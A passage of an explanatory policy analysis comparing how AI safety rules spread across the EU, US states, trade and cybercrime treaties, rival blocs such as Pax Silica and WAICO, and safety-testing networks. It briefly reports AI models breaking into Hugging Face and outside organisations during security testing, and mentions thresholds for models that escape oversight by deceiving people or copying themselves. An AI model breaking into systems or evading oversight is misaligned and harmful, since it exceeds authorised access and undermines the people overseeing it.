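The code requires safety frameworks, and most leading developers now have one, but this is not clear evidence of the code's influence. Several companies had published theirs before the code existed, after the promises they made in Seoul in 2024. The code may have made those frameworks more detailed or harder to abandon.

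Some developers may not be following the Act even within Europe. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that disclosures about training data remained vague and that the Commission doubted whether leading companies were complying.

The Act has at least given European officials a right to ask about events in American laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for programmers, during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its own had broken into three outside organisations. The Commission then sent questions to more than 30 AI companies around the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

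On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, as the AI Act requires, but she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

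Two American companies reported to Brussels on what went wrong in their own tests, which is a real extension of EU authority. But that extension concerns reporting after an accident. It is much less clear whether the EU has led the companies to isolate their test systems better, since the incidents themselves gave them an obvious reason to do so.

Bradford's second condition, the capacity to enforce, is also in doubt. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. By November the office was still asking questions. Virkkunen called this the usual first step and said formal investigations were possible.

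### California, New York and Illinois

The American states are a smaller test of the same idea, because companies can sell freely across state lines and no state can negotiate a treaty. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law specifically about the safety of frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and then agreed on amendments with the legislature.

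| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same group |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Must report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
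| Reports go to | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York mostly copied California's SB 53, but only after the governor negotiated down a stricter bill. That bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. California's example therefore helped spread the rule to a second large state, but it also gave opponents of a stricter rule a ready-made alternative.

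Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which adds independent audits. Under SB 53, a company can write its own framework, and the state can fine it for failing to follow what it wrote. But outsiders have few ways to check whether it does, apart from incident reports and employees who speak up, and audits address that gap.

The three laws don't amount to fragmentation as long as a developer can obey all of them at once. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's ordinary deadline, and an audit done for Illinois doesn't violate New York's rules. Bradford anticipated that when governments are strict about different things, a company that can't separate its markets may end up following a combination of rules stricter than any one government requires.

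These laws also spread beyond their states more easily than most. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and people in Berlin or Delhi can read it as easily as people in Sacramento, since a developer can hardly limit publication to one state. The obligation to follow the framework is enforceable only in California, but a developer would gain little from using different safety procedures for the same model in other states. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

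The EU should not get much credit for the California and New York laws, which may have continued an American policy that the federal government had abandoned. California's SB 53 does resemble the safety chapter of the EU's code, and legislators were finishing it just after the code appeared. But CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, describes both state laws as broadly consistent with the Biden administration's earlier approach.

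### Federal attempts to override state laws

Since 2025, the technology industry has sought federal pre-emption for AI, meaning federal law that overrides state law. Its first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, failed on 1 July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Trump then tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting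 state AI laws.

None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override a state law alone. The pressure may still have influenced Colorado. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's broad 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a version that EPIC says lacks many of the original safety and testing requirements.

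The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 53, so California's definition has reached a federal bill even though the bill would restrict what California can do. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft that limited the override to three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has proposed a similar state law, still thought that too long, calling it "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

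On 19 November Trahan outlined a version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Her office has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties would leave national and international risks to Washington but keep control over how people use AI in areas that states already oversee. That division could make frontier safety a federal responsibility.

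A floor would protect Illinois's audits, whereas the original clause could have blocked requirements like them. But it would do little for companies that want a single set of rules, because every state could still add its own. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. That is plausible for a small service in a small state, but a frontier developer is unlikely to give up California. Under a floor, someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective" when, for example, one state has a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

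After the elections of November 2026, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They will be short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need in practice, and well short of the two-thirds in both chambers needed to override a veto. A federal floor therefore needs some Republican votes and probably Trump's signature, so the state laws are likely to remain in force for some time unless a court strikes them down.

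### The precedent of car emissions

In 1967 Congress compromised between one national rule for car exhaust and fifty state rules. It barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but let California, which already had some, apply for a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones. States that do so must copy California's standards exactly, give manufacturers two years' notice, and do nothing that would force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal and California versions.

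The US Clean Air Act let other states adopt California's vehicle emission standards but not change them, so a strict rule could spread while manufacturers faced only two sets of standards, California's and the federal government's. More than a dozen states adopted at least some of California's rules, and federal standards often moved towards them later. Under the same arrangement for AI, New York could adopt SB 53 but not shorten the law's reporting deadline, and Illinois could add audits only if California did so first. Companies would have fewer rules to follow, but other states could no longer improve on California's law.

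The California effect also seems to have been weaker outside the car industry. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what states' overall pollution controls cost between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". This fits Bradford's conditions, because a car manufacturer wants to sell the same car in every state, while a paper mill in Ohio can ignore California's rules on factory smoke. Frontier models are more like cars, because developers sell the same model nationwide.

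The compromise lasted for decades but depended on federal permission. In 2022 California adopted a rule requiring all new cars sold there to be electric, hydrogen-powered or plug-in hybrids by 2035, and the Environmental Protection Agency granted a waiver in December 2024. Congress voted to cancel the waiver the following spring, using a procedure that needs only a simple majority. Both the Senate's parliamentarian and Congress's audit office had advised that the procedure did not apply to waivers. Trump signed the resolution on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

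The cancellation also affected the states that had copied California, because they may enforce only standards for which California holds a waiver. New York and Illinois have passed their own AI laws, so a successful lawsuit against SB 53 would not automatically void theirs.

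## Terms of entry and the rise of rival groups

American states that copied California's car standards had to adopt them unchanged, and lost them when Congress cancelled California's waiver. Countries that join an international agreement late often face similar terms. How good those terms are depends on who may apply, who decides on applications, and whether new members can later change the rules.

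An agreement can be lenient on one of these points and strict on another. Any EU state may apply to join Schengen, for example, but a single existing member can veto its entry. Outsiders that dislike the terms can stay out, and if there are enough of them, they can write their own rules.

### Fixed terms and bargained terms

The World Trade Organization (WTO) normally decides by consensus, so members that want to go further than the rest have made agreements among themselves. In December 1996, 29 participants signed the Information Technology Agreement, a promise to remove tariffs on computers, semiconductors and telecommunications equipment. The agreement would take effect only if states accounting for about 90 percent of world trade in these goods accepted it by April 1997. The original signatories accounted for a little over 80 percent, and enough others joined in time.

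The founders wanted this critical-mass clause because WTO members must normally offer one another the same tariffs. Brazil never joined, so it can charge tariffs on imported computers while its own exporters sell duty-free to everyone in the agreement. Because participants account for 90 percent of the trade, they lose little from such free riding.

More than eighty WTO members, accounting for about 97 percent of trade in the products covered, now take part in the Information Technology Agreement. They did not need to join to get the lower tariffs abroad, but some wanted cheaper parts for their own factories. China and several other late entrants to the WTO had to promise to join the agreement when they entered. India joined in 1997 and later blamed the agreement for damaging its electronics industry. When more than fifty members added 201 products in 2015, India did not take part but kept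 its earlier commitments.

The Government Procurement Agreement, by contrast, reserves its benefits for its parties, which let one another's companies bid for certain government contracts. Companies from elsewhere have no right to bid. Because the parties can withhold this access, they did not need to reach a 90 percent threshold before starting. Any WTO member may apply, but it must negotiate which ministries, cities and state companies it will open to foreign bidders, and all the existing parties must accept the terms. China applied in 2007 and was still negotiating in 2025, partly because the parties wanted it to include more state-owned enterprises.

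Kölliker's theory, that benefits which members can withhold draw outsiders in, suggests that the procurement agreement should attract more members than the technology agreement. But it covers only 49 WTO members, even counting all 27 EU states, far fewer than the technology agreement. What a state gives up probably explains much of the difference. Many governments use public contracts to support local companies, and a poor country may have few firms that could win contracts abroad. The terms of entry matter too. A candidate for the technology agreement can read the list of products and work out what zero tariffs would cost it, while a candidate for the procurement agreement learns what it must concede only by bargaining, and the demands can grow during the talks.

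An AI safety standard could copy the 90 percent clause, taking effect only once its members accounted for 90 percent of the computing power used to train frontier models. Because much of the benefit of safer models reaches outsiders, the clause would reassure states that they were not slowing their developers down alone. But any state with more than a tenth of that computing power could block the standard by staying out. The United States certainly has that much, and China may. A lower threshold would avoid this problem but would leave more development uncovered.

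### When outsiders have a veto

The technology agreement's participants did not need anyone's permission because each only lowered its own tariffs. But a new agreement with its own set of rules can enter the WTO's rulebook only if every WTO member consents, including those that don't plan to join.

This rule blocked the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which more than 120 members, many of them developing countries, finished negotiating in 2023. The agreement would commit them to publish their investment rules and speed up permits for foreign investors. India, joined at times by South Africa and Türkiye, opposed adding it to the rulebook. India again refused its consent at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, and the agreement was not added.

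Supporters of the agreement point out that it would place no obligations on India. India argues that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate, and that groups could use the same route to turn other finished texts into WTO law. States that had not wanted the negotiations would then face an established rule and pressure to sign it. This is a reasonable fear for a state whose main protection in the WTO is its right to say no, but that right also lets one government stop more than 120 others from using the organisation they all pay for.

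A core group on AI could avoid such a veto by writing a separate treaty, as the ozone treaty's founders did, but it would give up some legitimacy and the staff and procedures of an existing organisation.

States can end up applying different versions of a rule even after they have all agreed to it. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) gives the example of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, neighbours that were applying different versions of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. WTO members had approved an amendment making it easier to export cheap medicines, but it binds only those that have accepted it, which Côte d'Ivoire had done and Ghana had not. Neither objected to the other's version. If an AI standard needed a new test every few months and national parliaments had to approve each one, many different versions would be in force at once.

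### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime is the best case for studying how a core group can gain members and provoke a rival at the same time. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and opened it for signature in November 2001. Its parties must:

- make certain acts crimes, such as breaking into a computer or spreading a virus;
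- give their police the power to preserve, obtain and search computer data;
- help one another's investigations, including through a contact point that answers day and night.

The convention took effect in July 2004, when only Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania had ratified it. Unlike the ozone treaty, it could work with five small members, because its main benefit is help from other members. An investigator in Tallinn who needs a server's records in Zagreb before someone deletes them gains from the treaty even if Estonia and Croatia are the only members. Each new party adds another place where members can have evidence preserved. Membership became far more valuable when the United States ratified in 2006, because American companies hold so much of the world's email and other data.

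The convention had about 65 parties at the end of 2019 and about 80 by the end of 2025. More than 30 are outside Europe, including Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. The convention's obligations were not loosened to admit them, and later protocols added further obligations for states that wanted them.

A state outside the Council of Europe that did not help draft the Council's AI convention can join only by invitation, and every existing party must consent to the invitation. Once it joins, it has a seat on the committee that oversees the treaty and can help negotiate new protocols. But the Council's ministers adopt any amendments to the main text, and parties outside the Council have no vote in that decision, although no amendment takes effect until all parties have accepted it.

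Brazil and India objected that they had been asked to sign a treaty they had not helped to write. Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 and could have signed without an invitation, but it objected to a clause that it said violated sovereignty. The clause lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another without asking the other state's government, if a person with the legal right to disclose the data agrees.

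These two complaints had different effects. Brazil joined in 2022, so the potential gains for its police outweighed its lack of a say in the drafting. India has stayed out, and Russia set out to replace the treaty.

### The rival convention from the United Nations

In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian-backed resolution to begin drafting a global cybercrime treaty. The United States and the EU states voted against the resolution but took part in the negotiations, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote.

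The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention* reports that 72 countries signed at the ceremony. By October 2026, 95 had signed, according to a Russian official cited in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026).

The treaty needs 40 ratifications, not just signatures, to take effect. Vietnam ratified in April 2026 as the third state to do so, according to SGGP's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime* (VietnamPlus counted it second). In VietnamPlus's *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* (2026), the political scientist Carl Thayer nevertheless said that the remaining ratifications could arrive before the signing period closes on 31 December 2026. So for most of 2026 the Budapest Convention bound about eighty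 states, while the UN convention had a longer list of signatories but very few parties.

| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it | Council of Europe members and four other states | All UN members that wished to take part |
| Who may join | Council of Europe members, the four other drafters, and states that all parties agree to invite | Any state |
| Size | About 80 parties | 95 signatories in October 2026 |
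| Crimes that only this treaty covers | Copyright infringement | Grooming children online, sharing intimate images without consent, laundering the proceeds |
| Police access to data abroad without asking the government there | In limited cases | No |

Vietnam, the convention's host, clearly valued having helped write it. Stephen Nagy, a professor in Japan, told VietnamPlus that if the treaty works, countries such as Vietnam may become confident that they can lead international agreements themselves. Even with better terms, the Budapest group could not easily have offered Vietnam a founding role, because its treaty was already twenty years old.

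### Do the two treaties conflict?

For now the UN cybercrime convention and the Budapest Convention mostly overlap. The UN negotiators took much of their wording on hacking, interception, fraud and police powers from the Budapest Convention, so a country that has changed its laws for one has already made many of the changes the other requires. The UN text also lets states that already have an agreement on these matters keep using it. Britain, France and Australia, all parties to the Budapest Convention, signed the UN convention in Hanoi, though the United States did not. Estonia, one of the five states that brought the Budapest Convention into force, signed the UN convention in June 2026, as RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, reported.

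Human rights groups and technology companies have criticised the UN convention chiefly because it requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one that carries at least four years in prison. Some governments imprison people that long for criticising them. The Budapest Convention also lets its parties request electronic evidence of crimes that have nothing to do with computers, so much of the difference between the two treaties is in which governments can make requests. A party to the UN convention can refuse a request that it believes aims to punish someone for political opinions. Until the treaty is in use, it is hard to know whether governments will refuse such requests consistently.

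The two could still move apart. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals to add crimes to the UN convention before anyone has tried it out. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI, and to make advertising, payment and technical support companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's list is longer and includes extremism, offences involving historical content, and a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computers. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint and asked for evidence that existing treaties leave a gap.

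A protocol of this type would bind only the states that ratify it, and the convention needs at least sixty parties before they can adopt one. But the rules could become fully fragmented, with one group of states expecting companies that operate everywhere to remove and report material that another group protects. Governments have also not yet agreed on the convention's rules of procedure. According to Anjum and Abdalla, a negotiating session in January 2026 broke down over how far civil society groups may take part.

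The Budapest group failed to prevent a rival treaty but strongly influenced its contents. Its members had twenty years of practice and legal wording that others could borrow, and they stayed in the negotiations after losing the 2019 UN vote to prevent them. Had they boycotted the talks, Russia and China would have found it much easier to get their broader lists of crimes into the main text. The Budapest Convention also kept growing, and about fifteen states joined it after the 2019 vote.

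### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Two competing AI groups have existed since July 2026, and neither sets safety standards. The American-led Pax Silica covers the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI needs. *Who moves next in the global AI race?* (Yurieva, 2026) reports that it had 24 signatories by its second summit in June. The EU joined that month after settling disagreements with France. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece signed on the same day as the EU, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

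Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that groups such as the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to supporting AI innovation. According to XYZ, he presented Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. In his view, the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" can push states to invest in inefficient copies of what already exists elsewhere.

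The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 binds a smaller group within Pax Silica somewhat more closely. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories describe protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as "a shared endeavor". Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure ranges from ports to energy and communications networks.

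凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the Financial Times, points out that the Pax Silica declaration does not include a common list of controlled technologies or binding export controls. Most of the practical work will fall to five proposed working groups. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the participants discussed what these groups could deliver within six months. One group would deal with the security and resilience of AI, which is the closest Pax Silica comes to safety. The declaration does not require developers to test models, report accidents or stop at a capability threshold.

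Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, Anews reported. They do not seem to have signed by early December. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still listed ten signatories on 3 December, but this little-known site was writing about the November ceremony and could have missed later signatures. Some EU states worried that the American rules were too broad and might restrict Europe's freedom to regulate technology, according to 凤凰网. Since the EU, Germany and the Netherlands already belong to Pax Silica, a refusal to sign would suggest that they accept the group but not closer obligations within it.

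The declaration gives some support to China's complaint about closed and exclusive groupings. It refers to "aligned partners" but sets out no steps a state could take to qualify. Chinese companies could not gain entry by securing their chip factories better, because the group exists largely to reduce its members' dependence on China. Pax Silica's defenders can fairly answer that a government may choose its suppliers, and that China used its control of rare earths as a weapon in the trade war of 2025. That is a good case for a supply-chain club, but the group would be a poor model for a safety standard, which needs to include the developers its members trust least.

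### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's answer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) had signed within about two weeks, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total was 38 by mid-August.

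China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is still at an early stage. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that the ministry announced in November that China's legislature had ratified the agreement. A spokesperson said that China was taking the lead in ratifying, which implies that few others had finished. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree approving the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

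WAICO's terms of entry look much more generous than Pax Silica's. Shortly before the founding agreement, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the organization's proposed design with those of fourteen other AI institutions and agreements. They found that any sovereign state could join, whatever its political system. Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima Process instead expect members to share values like democracy and human rights.

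Guey and colleagues also scored what each institution emphasises, adding up to one point each for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting up to one point each for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU AI Act −2. They conclude that AI governance is acquiring a second pole built around sovereignty and development.

The score is a weak guide to how seriously WAICO would take safety. A body with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none for rights, would score +2, but so would a body with no interest in safety and slightly lower marks elsewhere. The Chinese action plan that accompanied the 2025 proposal lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. The comparison also sets a founding statement, where broad promises are easy to make, against detailed laws such as the AI Act. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and score institutional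 arrangements separately, giving WAICO one point out of five because nobody had yet specified its budget, secretariat or voting rules.

Without those rules, it is difficult to say how much influence a new member would have. An organisation can admit everyone and still leave the decisions to the state that pays for it. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan, one of the founders, wants to help shape international AI standards and has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia. A Kazakh minister spoke of competing for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules". Brazil and India had missed a similar opportunity with the Budapest Convention.

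WAICO's principles could also get in the way of a strong standard. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes WAICO's underlying doctrine, which China set out in a paper for the UN in July. Under this doctrine, each state has the right to choose its own path in digital technology, and others should respect that choice. A rule that forces every member to delay a dangerous model would restrict this right. The doctrine fits better with training courses and shared technology, which China says WAICO will concentrate on first.

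### States in both groups

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative, on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports that Kazakhstan's government hoped Pax Silica would bring investment, technology and AI infrastructure. It could also seek a voice in WAICO, because belonging to one group did not require breaking the other's rules.

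The US State Department drafted a letter to change that, addressed to the 35 signatories of a looser American statement on AI from June. Reuters saw the draft, and The Indian Express carried its report as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Officials wrote that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" that had conflicting expectations, adding, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not learn when officials planned to send it or whether they might change it first.

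Reuters knew of no state other than Kazakhstan in both groups, but The Astana Times lists Qatar, which signed the San Francisco Declaration, among WAICO's founders. One of the two reports must be wrong or out of date. If Qatar does belong to both groups, Washington let it into the inner group a few months after drafting the letter, which would suggest that the demand to choose is negotiable.

A demand that members stay out of a rival group can shrink both groups. Suppose ten states can join group A, group B or both. Six of them gain 3 from A and 2 from B, while the other four gain 2 from A and 3 from B. If they may join both, all ten do, and each gains 5. If A then expels anyone who belongs to B, six states stay with A and four choose B, so A loses four members, B loses six, and each state gains only 3. The demand therefore makes sense if A mainly wants to weaken B, but is self-defeating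 if A wants as many states as possible to follow its rules. Reuters describes the American aim as depriving China of resources such as minerals, so Washington may accept a smaller group to achieve it.

Countries with more to offer can resist choosing between the United States and China for longer. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which have advanced technology industries and close ties to both powers. She argues that such states can delay commitments, side with each power on different subjects, and act as go-betweens. Since neither Washington nor Beijing can easily verify what the other's AI systems do, a third country with trusted auditors might certify them for both. All three countries have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, so they have taken the American side on supply chains. They could still have a role in testing, but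 China would be less likely to trust an inspector from a country that has promised to protect sensitive technology from hostile actors.

Europe's position is another reason to doubt that two neat blocs will form. Yurieva thinks the EU will most likely stay in Pax Silica while keeping its own AI rules and building its own infrastructure. American companies may then face European safety duties even though their government and the EU belong to the same group.

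The groups therefore divide AI suppliers and political loyalties more than safety rules. A state that belonged to both groups would not currently have to give its developers conflicting instructions about testing. This could change if Pax Silica's working group on security wrote its own tests for models, WAICO wrote different ones, and each group's members bought only models that had passed their group's tests. A Kazakh company running a Chinese open model on American chips might then be unable to satisfy both. Until that happens, members of either group can still join a separate safety agreement, and the United States and China are discussing how to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

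## Governments that have moved first on AI safety

A government that joins Pax Silica or the Chinese-led cooperation organisation can still accept safety rules elsewhere, and since 2024 governments have formed several groups for that purpose. Ministers made the most specific promise, and one of the earliest, in Seoul in May 2024, when they said they would work out together at what point a model becomes too dangerous.

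### The thresholds promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit produced two government texts that are easy to confuse. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, also counts eleven signatories. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer and more practical statement. The 27 countries included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. China signed neither text.

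The companies at the summit had just promised to set thresholds, but each could choose its own. The ministers wanted thresholds that governments would share. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples included a model that gives real help to a group making chemical or biological weapons, and one that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They aimed to develop proposals before the next full summit, in Paris in February 2025.

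The ministers' proposals for shared thresholds, which would have closed the largest gap in the company commitments, never appeared. The French organisers turned the Paris meeting into an "AI Action Summit" about innovation and investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussion of risk as "excised" rather than deprioritised. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Trump had also returned to office three weeks earlier, replacing the American administration that had signed in Seoul.

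In the final statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* reproduces, governments praised the earlier summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic language, "noting" a commitment is about the weakest way to mention it.

About sixty countries and organisations signed the statement in Paris, compared with 29 at Bletchley Park. China returned as a signatory, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. The number of signatories roughly doubled in fifteen months while the safety content almost disappeared, so judging the statement by its signatures alone would make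 it look like a success.

### The institutes that test models together

Government scientists kept working together after ministers turned to other issues. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco, with testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

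Their main joint activity is running the same tests on the same models and comparing the results. This matters because a common market for AI models would require governments to accept one another's test results, which they can't do if two competent institutes get different scores for the same model.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts not in a document it was given, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could affect the score. A larger exercise in 2025 tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes then tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, leaked sensitive information,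 assisted fraud or could conduct cyberattacks.

The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes didn't need a developer's permission. The exercises were therefore good practice in measurement but a weak test of whether a group of governments could examine an unreleased model and delay its release. The network has no power to do so, and the British and American institutes arrange access to unreleased models directly with the developers.

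In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in their institute's name, and the Americans had dropped "safety" from theirs. The network had no common safety rule to abandon, so the new name does not prove a retreat. The more technical name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The ten members were the same as a year earlier, and China was still not among them.

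The network is the only standing group of governments on AI testing that the United States has stayed in while other American commitments lapsed. Its members give up very little, because they share methods but each government still decides how to respond to a bad result.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the Budapest Convention, has written the first legally binding treaty on AI. All 46 of its member states took part in the negotiations, along with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Ten parties signed that day, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed within a year.

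Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must require some form of risk assessment over a system's life, offer remedies to people it harms, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. They don't have to set a capability threshold or test models before release.

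The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention disagreed most about private companies. The American negotiators wanted the obligations to cover only governments unless a state chose otherwise, while many civil society groups wanted them to cover everyone. Under the compromise, the convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each party declares whether it will apply the obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". This kept the United States in the treaty, but it lets a government comply while asking much less of its developers than of its own ministries. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

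The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. By September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. Parties to the convention get no services from one another, whereas the first members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime could call on one another's police. A government that ratifies the AI convention early takes on duties towards people in its own country, and it could have adopted those duties without a treaty.

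The AI convention's threshold for entry into force also does not depend on where AI is developed, whereas the ozone treaty required ratifying states to account for a set share of world consumption as well as a minimum number of ratifications. Iceland, Moldova, Andorra, San Marino and Norway could bring the AI convention into force, although they do hardly any frontier AI development between them.

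### The call for control of frontier AI models

On 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text and the names. The leaders wanted three things:

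- Companies should publish their safety procedures and accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluators.
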